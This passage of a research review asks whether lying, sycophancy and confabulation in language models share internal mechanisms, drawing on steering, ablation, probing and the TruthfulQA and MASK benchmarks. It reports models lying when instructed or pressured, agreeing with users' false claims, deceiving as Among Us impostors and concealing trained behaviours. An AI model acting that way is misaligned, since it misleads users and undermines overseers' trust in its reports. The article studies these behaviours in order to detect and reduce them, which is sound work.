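# Whether lying, sycophancy and confabulation share internal mechanisms in language models

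## Three kinds of untrue output and how a shared cause is tested

Large language models produce false statements in several ways. A model lies when it states something that it internally represents as false. It is sycophantic when it agrees with a user, or gives in to one, at the expense of accuracy. It confabulates when it gives a made-up or wrong answer as if it knew the answer. Most papers call this "hallucination."

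Researchers who study model internals disagree about whether lying, sycophancy and confabulation come from one internal computation or several. If they share a cause, a single monitor could catch every kind of falsehood, and a change that reduced sycophancy would also reduce lying. Otherwise, a model could become less sycophantic and remain just as likely to lie. The experiments need direct access to a model's internal activity, so most use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These are usually much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

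### One wrong answer, three reasons

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the capital of Australia and the assistant answers "Sydney". The capital is Canberra.

The assistant may be lying. In instructed lying, someone tells it to give false answers. For example, its operator might tell it to answer geography questions wrongly. If it answers "Canberra" every time without that instruction, then it represents the right answer but gives a different one. In uninstructed lying, which some papers call spontaneous deception, nobody asks for the falsehood, but the situation gives the assistant a reason to state it. For example, a customer might ask whether Sydney is the capital when the assistant is selling a "capital city tour" that only visits Sydney. In both cases, "lying" describes what the model represents and doesn't imply conscious intent.

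Or the assistant may be agreeing with a user who wrote, "It's Sydney, isn't it?", which is sycophancy. Here too the model answers "Canberra" to a neutral question, so it has the right answer stored. But the user's remark could act as evidence that shifts the model's estimate, so it is less clear what the model represents as true when it agrees. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates factual sycophancy, where a right answer exists, from opinion sycophancy, such as agreeing that Sydney is a nicer place to live than Canberra, which has no right answer.

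Finally, the assistant may be a small model whose training left no firm link between Australia and Canberra. It answers "Sydney", a plausible completion because Sydney is the country's most famous city. This is confabulation, since the model has no correct answer to withhold.

A model can confabulate even when it has the relevant fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort wrong answers by whether the model has the fact and how certain it is of its reply. They put trivia questions directly to Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and counted a fact as absent if the model consistently failed. If it consistently succeeded, they asked the same question in other harmless settings and still found errors, some of them made with high certainty. When a model answers "Canberra" if asked directly for Australia's capital but confidently answers "Sydney" under a slightly different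 prompt, the second answer looks very much like a lie. Testing is needed to determine whether the model also represents "Sydney" as false while giving that answer.

### Existing taxonomies

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an example much like the Australian one, in which a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack information and complete a familiar pattern, it may agree because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve. The paper classifies misleading outputs by how goal-directed they are, by what they misrepresent (seven categories, from facts about the world to the model's own objectives) and by their form, which can be fabrication, omission or "pragmatic distortion" (a true statement that misleads). Confabulation and most current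 sycophancy fall at the "behavioural" end of the goal-directedness scale, as side effects of training, while falsehoods that a model selects because they advance an objective fall at the "strategic" end.

Shi and colleagues applied the scheme to 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Research on common mechanisms inherits this bias, so it mostly covers plain false assertions.

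*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its body. A dog that has learned to whine at the door in order to play outside shows conditioned deception. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving tactically, because the bluff depends on what the opponent will come to believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably shows conditioned deception. Smith and colleagues warn that low-level and high-level deception need not have much in common internally. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) divides lies into white and malicious ones, and into lies of commission and of omission.

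The strictest standard comes from Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, who requires an intent to mislead and lists four ways of inferring too much from a false output:

- A later explanation may be an invention made after the fact, and no evidence of an earlier decision.
- A false answer may be the luck of the draw. Models usually pick each word at random in proportion to its score, so a model that favours "Canberra" nine to one will still say "Sydney" about one time in ten.
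- A real preference for the false answer may have nothing to do with any gain from misleading the listener.
- A deceptive strategy may come from the prompt or the training data, and not have originated in the model.

Defining a lie as a statement the model represents as false avoids the question of intent. Lying in this sense is a weaker notion than strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues expect it to be easier to elicit. Applying the definition still requires a way to establish what the model represents.

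### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the list has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. An activation, written *h* below, is the contents of the list at one layer and one token. It can be pictured as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

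Two kinds of component write to the stream, attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, as the model completes "The capital of Australia is", a head can carry information from "Australia" to the last token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. Each responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed vector. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in these neurons.

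A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a language or a topic.

### Directions, steering and ablation

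Many experiments assume that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space. The usual way to find one is to collect activations with the behaviour and without it, and subtract the averages:

d = (mean of *h* with the behaviour) − (mean of *h* without it)

The meaning of *d* depends on which examples are contrasted. Contrasting an assistant told to lie with the same assistant answering honestly gives a direction for instructed lying. Contrasting true sentences with false ones gives a true/false direction, which some papers also call a lying direction, although a model that is only processing a false sentence is not lying. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tests directions taken from the weights of a trained classifier and the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder.

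Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α should raise the behaviour and a negative α should lower it. Ablation removes the direction altogether. In the form given in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), one first scales *d* to length 1, which gives u = d/‖d‖, and then subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *u*:

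h′ = h − (h·u)u

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the activations are (3, 6) and (5, 4) with lying, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) without it. The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is *d* = (3, 4). Dividing *d* by its length, 5, gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). For a new activation *h* = (5, 5), steering with *α* = −1 gives (2, 1), which is close to the mean without lying. Ablation instead removes the component of *h* along *u*, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7*u* = (4.2, 5.6) from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *u*.

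Ablation removes more than is needed to match the honest average, (1, 1), because it sets the component along *u* to zero, while the honest average has a component of 1.4. *Centered Ablation* (2026) describes earlier work on refusal that centers ablation on the average of ordinary activations instead of zero, reportedly to keep the model from collapsing. In the example, this removes only the excess over the honest average, 5.6, and gives (1.64, 0.52).

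### Comparing, reading and switching off

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. If sycophancy had the direction (4, 3), its cosine with the lying direction (3, 4) would be 24/25, or 0.96, and ablating the lying direction would also remove most of the sycophancy direction. If sycophancy had the direction (4, −3), the cosine would be 0 and the ablation would not affect it. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0, so a cosine of 0.2 can be far from chance even though the overlap is small.

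A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of activation values, trained to detect a property such as whether a statement is false. AUROC measures its performance as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. In the example above, the components along *u* are 6.6 and 6.2 for the lying activations and 1.6 and 1.2 for the honest ones. The AUROC is 1.0 because both lying values are higher than both honest ones.

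An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. In *Centered Ablation*, the direction that best separated the classes was the least effective one to ablate.

Head ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a component. The experimenter replaces one attention head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts. If the assistant stops saying "Sydney" when told to lie but still answers neutral questions correctly, the head was contributing to the lie. In patching, the experimenter runs the model once with an honest prompt and once with a prompt that tells it to lie, then replaces an activation in the lying run with the one from the same place in the honest run. If the answer changes to "Canberra", the activation at that place affects whether the model lies.

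### The intervention grid

With these tools the question of a common cause becomes a table of experiments. Each row is an intervention derived from one behaviour, for instance the ablation of a direction computed from examples of lying. Each column is a behaviour that the experimenter then measures. Raj writes the entry for source behaviour *i* and measured behaviour *j* as a difference:

T(i→j) = (score for *j* under the intervention from *i*) − (score for *j* without it)

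The table below uses invented numbers to show four patterns such a grid could take. Each cell lists the fall in lying / sycophancy / confabulation, in percentage points.

| Intervention derived from | One mechanism | Separate mechanisms | Lying and sycophancy share one | A common part plus separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 30 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 0 / 0 | 30 / 30 / 0 | 30 / 12 / 12 |
| Sycophancy | 30 / 30 / 30 | 0 / 30 / 0 | 30 / 30 / 0 | 12 / 30 / 12 |
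| Confabulation | 30 / 30 / 30 | 0 / 0 / 30 | 0 / 0 / 30 | 12 / 12 / 30 |

Real grids may be less symmetrical. For example, lying might take two steps, looking up the right answer and then replacing it, while sycophancy uses only the replacement step. An intervention derived from sycophancy would then disrupt replacement and reduce both behaviours, but one derived from lying might disrupt only the lookup and leave sycophancy unchanged. An experimenter who tested only one of these interventions could conclude either that the behaviours share a mechanism or that they don't, depending on which one they tested.

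Each intervention must also reduce the behaviour it was derived from, which is what the diagonal of the grid tests. If an intervention derived from sycophancy fails to reduce sycophancy, its failure to reduce lying is not evidence about whether the two share a mechanism. The grid also needs a row for random directions of equal length, since any large enough push changes a model's behaviour somehow. Raj ran this control on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The learned directions shifted the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points on average, and the random ones by almost nothing.

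Raj also filled in a grid of this type for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination but not lying. Raj steered along each behaviour's direction and measured the other six behaviours, at seven depths in each of the four models, which gave 1,176 entries. Directions with a higher cosine similarity tended to push each other's behaviours the same way, but the correlation was only 0.29. The absolute value of the cosine was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect (0.04). These correlations are too weak for comparing directions to replace running the interventions.

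### Why accuracy belongs beside honesty

An intervention can produce the "one mechanism" pattern by damaging the model. If steering makes the assistant reply "I can't say" to everything, all three behaviours disappear together. Damage to knowledge is harder to spot. A model that no longer knows that Canberra is Australia's capital can't lie about it, so its measured lying falls while its confabulation rises. To detect this loss, researchers need a separate check in which they ask the model neutral questions and mark its answers.

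Side effects like these are common. Yang and colleagues compared 23 ways of controlling Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, and no activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more collateral harm. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the coherence and relevance of answers fell steadily as steering grew stronger. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three standard tests within 3 percentage points, but the models still lost about 10 points on average on a grade-school mathematics test not used to choose those strengths. The 10-point figure is rough because it is based on 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear loss on their own.

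Steering cannot supply a fact the model never learned, so confabulation needs particular care here. Simhi and colleagues used this limit to check how they had sorted the errors. Steering reduced errors by as much as 22% where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% where it did not. In the Australian example, the best improvement available to the model that lacks the fact is to answer "I don't know". Counting only correct answers would miss that improvement, and counting only false answers would give the best score to a model that never answers.

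Many studies rely on two benchmarks that treat accuracy and honesty very differently. One of them, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, including one about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore passes, so Lin and colleagues also score informativeness. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The test doesn't show whether a model that gave a false answer knew it was false. In a later post, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) say that the score depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation".

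The multiple-choice versions can also be partly solved from the answers alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced it with a two-choice version, but that has surface cues too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of the answer text, such as its length and number of negations. Without the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A direction computed from these answers may therefore partly reflect whether a sentence opens with a negation, rather than whether it is true.

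*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For each of about 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues pressure the model to assert something false, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They also ask it about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. A second language model extracts what each answer asserts. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts that belief counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. Ren and colleagues define lying as involving an intent to mislead, but they build that intent into the scenarios rather than test for it.

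Applied to the Australian example, the two standards come apart:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | By MASK's standard | By TruthfulQA's standard (answer under pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Lie; accurate belief | False |
| Sydney | Sydney | No lie; inaccurate belief | False |
| Canberra | "I'd rather not say" | Evasion, not a lie; accurate belief | Truthful but uninformative |
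| Changes each time | Sydney | No belief, so no lie | False |

Ren and colleagues found that, across model families, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell somewhat (−0.60). In early 2025, the rate of lying on MASK ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Some later models score much better. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3%. Ren and colleagues compute the honesty score as one minus the rate of lying, so an evasion raises it as much as an honest answer does. MASK also has a normalised honesty score, which counts only cases where the evaluators can identify what the model knows.

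MASK's labels depend on the model taking the scenario seriously and keeping the same belief when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues question both assumptions. In one scenario, a secret service agent must tell the President whether a secure facility has had a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions describing its ramrod posture, which suggests that it was writing fiction. Smith and colleagues also told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept to that identity even when questioned. They concluded that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If they are right, "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie, even though it contradicts what Gemini says in a neutral setting.

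## The view that one honesty direction governs them all

The simplest account is that a model's activations have a single direction that runs from honest to dishonest output. Lying, sycophancy and confabulation would all occur when the activations lie too far towards the dishonest end, and pushing them back would reduce all three. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers built a direction from one kind of untruth and found that it changed another.

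### From flattering opinions to false facts

Nina Panickssery ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 on the base version of Llama 2 7B. It used questions from the AI company Anthropic in which users describe themselves and then ask for an opinion. For example, a user might mention being conservative and ask whether government should be bigger or smaller. The sycophantic answer matches the user's politics, but neither answer is objectively correct. Panickssery ran the model on 5,000 pairs of texts, where both texts had the same question but only one had the sycophantic answer. To get the steering vector, Panickssery averaged the difference between the two texts' activations at the last token in layer 29 of 32.

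In a first check, Panickssery steered the model while it answered 200 TruthfulQA questions, and GPT-4 marked the answers against the benchmark's reference answers. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model less truthful, and subtracting it made the model more truthful. The vector also raised and lowered sycophancy on a separate set of questions written to provoke it, though the effect was weaker than on TruthfulQA.

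The vector came from questions with no right answer, so it could not simply have encoded which facts are true. Panickssery proposed that both behaviours involve modelling what a person believes or wants to hear. Many people may think, for instance, that South America lies west of Florida. A model could represent the real geography and still give the popular answer, because it is predicting what a person would say.

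Panickssery considered the alternative that a model has many separate pictures of the world, such as a flat-earther's and a geographer's, and that the most accurate one has no special status. Such a model would have no general direction towards the truth, so making it less sycophantic about politics would give no reason to expect better answers about geography. Since truthfulness did improve, Panickssery concluded that opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy share a cause "to some extent".

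### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed the technique into a general method and applied it to chat models. They write a multiple-choice question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. They run the model on the question twice, ending the text with a different answer letter each time, and average the difference over many questions:

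v = average of [*h*(question + letter showing the behaviour) − *h*(question + opposite letter)]

The two texts differ only in the final letter, so most of what is specific to the question cancels out. Steering adds a multiple of *v* at every token after the user's prompt. In one example, a user tells Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert and asks what it thinks. The model calls this a great idea when twice the sycophancy vector is added, and advises against it when the same amount is subtracted.

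Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, and used GPT-4 to write the hallucination questions. The table gives results for Llama 2 13B Chat, steered at layer 13. Each number is the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to build the vector.

| Vector, tested on its own behaviour | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
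|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the hallucination vector increased hallucination, and subtracting it reduced hallucination. Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy, but adding it also reduced sycophancy slightly, and the same thing happened when a system prompt asked for sycophancy or warned against it. Layer 13 may not have been the best place to steer, since the strongest effects in the 13B model usually came at layer 14 or 15. In free-form answers rated by GPT-4, all seven vectors moved their target behaviours in the intended directions. Subtracting the sycophancy vector also improved performance on TruthfulQA, as it had in the base model.

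The table shows only how steering with each vector affects that vector's own trait. Hallucination and sycophancy could each have a working vector whether they share one mechanism or have two separate ones. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to steer with the hallucination vector and measure sycophancy, then do the reverse.

Even then the examples would need checking, because a made-up answer can also go along with the user. Asked what role rainbows and dreams play in the ecosystem, Llama 2 7B Chat replied that they "serve as a source of magic and wonder". The model made this up, but it also accepted the question's assumption that they have a role. If many of the hallucination questions resemble this one, a vector built from them could reduce sycophancy simply because the two sets of examples overlap.

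### Why the TruthfulQA result is ambiguous

Readers of Panickssery's first results pointed out the lack of a comparison with an unrelated vector. On TruthfulQA, the answer people usually give often differs from the literally true one, so almost any disturbance might switch a model from one to the other. One reader suggested trying vectors for contrasts such as love and hate or big and small, but called the idea very speculative.

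The signs of the effect are weak evidence on this question, because if every vector pushed the model towards one of the two answers, about half would make it more truthful when subtracted and less truthful when added. Raj's random directions had almost no effect in models of similar size, which makes a purely random effect less likely. But Raj measured other behaviours, and a meaningful, unrelated vector could still have a larger effect than a random one.

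A second objection was that the vector might control how much the model uses earlier conversation. In the sycophancy data the user's self-description comes first, so a model that ignored it would flatter less. Panickssery thought this unlikely and compared the vector with the model's activations as it produced different words. The vector pointed away from the activations for "truth" and "honesty" and towards those for "agree" and "sycophancy". Steering also changed the model's answer to whether sounding good matters more than being correct. These checks suggest that the vector is related to agreement, but they don't establish that it is related to facts.

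Another reader asked whether subtracting the vector makes the model independent or merely contrarian. An independent model would give conservatives and liberals the same answer about the size of government, while a contrarian one would disagree with both. The difference matters for TruthfulQA because a model that was less likely to repeat what people say would score higher even if it were no better at telling what is true. It might also score higher by starting more answers with "No", because many of the benchmark's true answers open with a negation.

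The result supports a link between flattering a user and repeating a common misconception. Both involve saying what people believe, so one vector could plausibly affect both. Confabulating an obscure date or a citation is different, because there may be no popular answer to copy. Panickssery noted that Llama 2 7B got some TruthfulQA questions consistently wrong because it lacked the relevant knowledge, and steering can't supply that. The effect also may not hold in reverse, since later work found that a truth vector left sycophancy unchanged.

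There is some evidence against a single direction even within TruthfulQA. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) computed steering vectors for the benchmark's different categories of error, which it calls hallucinations, and found that the vectors formed distinct clusters. The method therefore uses several vectors and adjusts the steering strength with a truthfulness probe. It improved truthfulness across all 38 categories, with a relative gain of 142% for the original LLaMA. The use of several vectors suggests that one is not enough, but the clusters may partly reflect subject matter, since a vector from questions about law could differ from one about health for reasons unrelated to truth. The vectors could also share a common component.

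### Deception features in a larger model

A more direct claim for a general honesty axis comes from research on whether models say they are conscious. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. While it answered, they steered it with sparse autoencoder features related to deception and roleplay. One was labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", and another concerned the assistant playing a character.

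In each trial, Berg and colleagues picked two to four of these features at random and either suppressed or amplified them all. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of the 50 with them amplified. This was the opposite of what they expected to see if such claims were a performance.

Berg and colleagues then applied the same steering to all 817 TruthfulQA questions, to see whether the features affected honesty on other subjects. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 question categories that allowed a comparison. They inferred that the features "could load on a domain-general honesty axis" and were not just a matter of style.

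However, they give no score for the unsteered model, so we can't tell whether suppressing the deception features made Llama 3.3 70B more truthful. If the model normally scores 0.30 under this marking scheme, it did. If it normally scores 0.44, suppression had no effect and amplification made the model less truthful. If it normally scores 0.60, both interventions made it less truthful, amplification more so.

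Amplification could also lower the score without affecting any honesty mechanism. A model pushed towards roleplay may answer as a character who believes in superstitions, and a model pushed towards the topic of deception may write about tricks instead of answering. Steering with the same number of unrelated features would help to separate these possibilities, but Berg and colleagues report no such test. They checked whether steering undid the model's safety training, using prompts about violence, sex, politics, self-harm and toxic language. Most scores stayed near the bottom of a five-point scale. Amplification raised the toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05 and the political bias score from 1.35 to 1.90, which they did not consider a systematic effect. These results make it less likely that steering just undid the safety training, but they do not rule out that it disrupted the model more generally.

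Another problem is that the language model marking the answers saw each question and answer but not the benchmark's reference answer, and could only choose "truthful" or "deceptive", with no option for an honest mistake. If Llama repeated a misconception because it had learned nothing better, the marker would still have to use one of those two labels. The drop from 0.44 to 0.20 could therefore include lies, confabulations and answers given in character, in unknown proportions.

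The consciousness results don't add a second case of increased honesty either, because nobody can check whether those answers are true. The experiment also used several features, each with its own direction. Berg and colleagues plotted six of them separately and found similar effects on claims of consciousness. A common axis would produce that similarity, but so would six separate mechanisms that lead to the same answer.

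### Honesty steering on MASK

The strongest results for a general direction concern lying itself. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the same user messages under system prompts that told it either to be truthful or to deceive. They averaged the activations over each of the model's answers and trained a linear classifier to separate the honest answers from the dishonest ones. They took the direction from the classifier's weights and the boundary between honest and dishonest activations from its threshold.

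They used the direction in three ways. Suppose honest answers average 6 along this direction, dishonest answers average 2, and the boundary between them is at 4.

- Fixed steering adds the same amount everywhere. If that amount is 4, a token at 1 moves to 5, and a token at 7 moves to 11 although it was already on the honest side.
- Target steering moves only tokens below the boundary and sends them all to one value. With a target of 6, tokens at 1 and at 3.9 both move to 6.
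- Mirror steering also moves only tokens below the boundary, but reflects them across it. A token at 1 moves to 7, while one at 3.9 moves only to 4.1.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the honesty score on 1,000 MASK scenarios rose modestly, from 51.4% to between 58.0% and 65.3%, depending on the method. Herbster and colleagues then built a new set of training examples, reported much larger gains in a revised version, and repeated the test on Qwen3.6-27B. The last column below shows how often another model preferred the steered Llama's answers to the unsteered Llama's on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. 50% means no loss of quality.

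| Steering | MASK honesty, Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty, Qwen3.6-27B | AlpacaEval win rate, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.2% | 50% |
| Fixed | 77.1% | 78.8% | about 9% |
| Target | 81.2% | 78.4% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | 76.0% | about 42% |

The method with the highest honesty score on Llama was thus also one of the two that most harmed its ordinary answers. Herbster and colleagues explain that activations from everyday tasks lie near or below the boundary in this model, so target steering greatly changes text that was never dishonest. Mirror steering barely moves tokens near the boundary, and its result is more persuasive because MASK counts evasive answers as honest and a model that answers badly may have more trouble telling a convincing lie. On Qwen, target steering caused little loss on the general benchmarks, so the gain in honesty doesn't always come with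 such damage.

The gains differed between kinds of scenario. In the first version, fixed steering raised the score from 39% to 78% when the task was to produce disinformation, and from 39% to 65% when the prompt supplied the relevant facts. The score rose less when the model had to continue a text (from 55% to 63%) and in scenarios involving statistics (from 36% to 41%). Herbster and colleagues note that the larger gains came in scenarios that resembled the training examples. A direction that controlled all lying would probably work more evenly.

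The direction did transfer to lies that no system prompt had requested. In the social deduction game Among Us, two "impostors" win by deceiving the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The 80% is better evidence, because target steering had badly harmed Llama's general performance and some of the 95% may come from impostors playing worse. The direction also raised an investigating agent's success rate at finding behaviours that other versions of Llama had been trained to conceal, from 42–44% to 83–91%. After training on risky financial advice had cut a model's MASK honesty to 46.2%, target steering raised it to 79.4%.

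Part of the evidence fits a less general explanation, that the direction partly represents the instruction the model was given. The training examples contrast an instruction to deceive with an instruction to be truthful. Herbster and colleagues tested this indirectly by steering Llama either at every token, including the prompt, or only while it wrote its answer. Under a dishonest system prompt, Llama's honesty score without steering was 24 out of 100. Fixed steering at every token raised it to 75, while steering only the answer raised it to 38. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to reply. If so, much of the gain comes from the model no longer following an order to lie, and little from correcting falsehoods as it produces them. That mechanism would not apply when a model confabulates in reply to an ordinary question, because there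 is no instruction to lie.

The experiments also leave sycophancy largely untested. In the first version, 30 of the 90 training scenarios involved a user who held a false or one-sided view, such as the belief that Einstein failed maths at school, and the dishonest system prompts told the model to agree. As expected, steering with a vector trained on such examples reduced instructed agreement in five-turn conversations where the user kept making false claims. Honesty reached about 70 out of 100 with steering, compared with less than 8 without it. But the system prompt in those conversations told the model to be dishonest, so they don't show what happens when a model agrees with a user without being told to.

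MASK provides no evidence about confabulation because it excludes honest error by design. A consistent mistake lowers only the accuracy score, so a vector could eliminate every lie on MASK while the model kept inventing answers as often as before, or more often.

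## The view that models detect a falsehood and then override it

Lying and sycophancy could share a mechanism that detects false statements and that the model must override to make them. On this view, a model told to lie detects that an answer is false and gives it anyway, and a sycophantic model does the same when it agrees with a user's false claim. Confabulation would mostly fall outside this account, because a model that lacks a fact has nothing to check a claim against.

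Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Pandey tested twelve open-weight models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

### What the experiments contrast

Pandey took questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and wrote pairs of prompts for several tasks. With the Australian example, three of the pairs would look like this:

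| Pandey's name for the task | One prompt | The other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user believes the capital is Sydney and asks if that is correct | The same, with Canberra |
| Factual lying | Is it true or false that the capital is Sydney? | The same, with Canberra |
| Instructed lying | A "dishonest assistant" must assert that it is Sydney | An "honest assistant" must answer truthfully |

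The name "factual lying" is misleading, because the model in that task only judges whether a statement is true. The task contrasts true statements with false ones. The sycophancy pair similarly compares prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, whether or not the model goes on to agree. Both pairs therefore vary the truth of a claim in the prompt, and only the instructed-lying pair includes prompts that require a lie.

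### How many heads the tasks share

For each task, Pandey ranked a model's attention heads by how much their output differed between the two prompts, then compared the top heads across tasks. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, Pandey compared the top 15. Two unrelated lists of 15 would share about 1.08 heads on average (15 × 15/208). The lists for sycophancy and the true/false contrast shared 13, which is 12 times the number expected by chance.

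| Model | Heads | Heads on each list | Shared | Share of the list | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 | 58% | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 | 62% | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 74% | 25 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,472 | 39 | 26 | 67% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% | 56 |

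Across all twelve models, 40% to 87% of the heads on each list were shared. The multiples in the last column exaggerate the overlap in larger models. Each list is about as long as the square root of the model's number of heads, so about one head would overlap by chance in every model. The multiple is therefore roughly the number of shared heads, which grows with the length of the list. Llama-3.1-70B has a multiple nearly five times that of Gemma-2-2B but shares a slightly smaller fraction of its list.

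The overlap with instructed lying was lower, between 25% and 74%. In Gemma-2-2B the lists shared 6 heads, about 5.5 times chance. Pandey's control tasks, which had nothing to do with falsehood, gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance. Some heads respond strongly to almost any change in a prompt, so two unrelated tasks will share more heads than two random lists would. The head count in this model is therefore not evidence of a special link between sycophancy and lying on instruction. The overlap of 13 heads is well above the controls, but it is between two tasks in which the model evaluates a claim.

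Some of that overlap may reflect evaluation in general. Pandey repeated the comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, using sparse autoencoder features instead of heads, and added a task in which the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Sycophancy and the true/false contrast shared 41 of their top 100 features, sycophancy and film reviews shared 24, and the true/false contrast and film reviews shared 32. Pandey concluded that the shared mechanism evaluates many kinds of statements, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

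Ranking heads by the size of their output also has a weakness, since a head can write a large vector that later layers don't use. Pandey therefore ranked the heads in three small models a second time, by how much patching each one changed the answer. In this ranking, the top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for the true/false contrast shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is more than the 0.2 expected by chance among Llama's 1,024 heads, but it is much weaker support for one shared set.

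### Connections between the heads

Two tasks could use the same heads but connect them differently. Pandey tested for this with path patching, which replaces only the part of a head's output that reaches one chosen destination, such as a later head. This measures each connection's importance separately. The measures for sycophancy, the true/false contrast and instructed lying had correlations above 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.988 and 0.995 in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

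These correlations are the paper's best evidence that instructed lying belongs with the other two tasks. But in the head count for Gemma-2-2B, instructed lying did no better than the controls. The correlations may be high because a model needs certain connections to answer any question about a trivia fact, and those connections would matter about equally in all three tasks. A few very strong connections can also produce a high correlation on their own. Controls were important for interpreting the head counts, and the connections also need to be compared with those in a task unrelated to falsehood.

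### Switching the heads off

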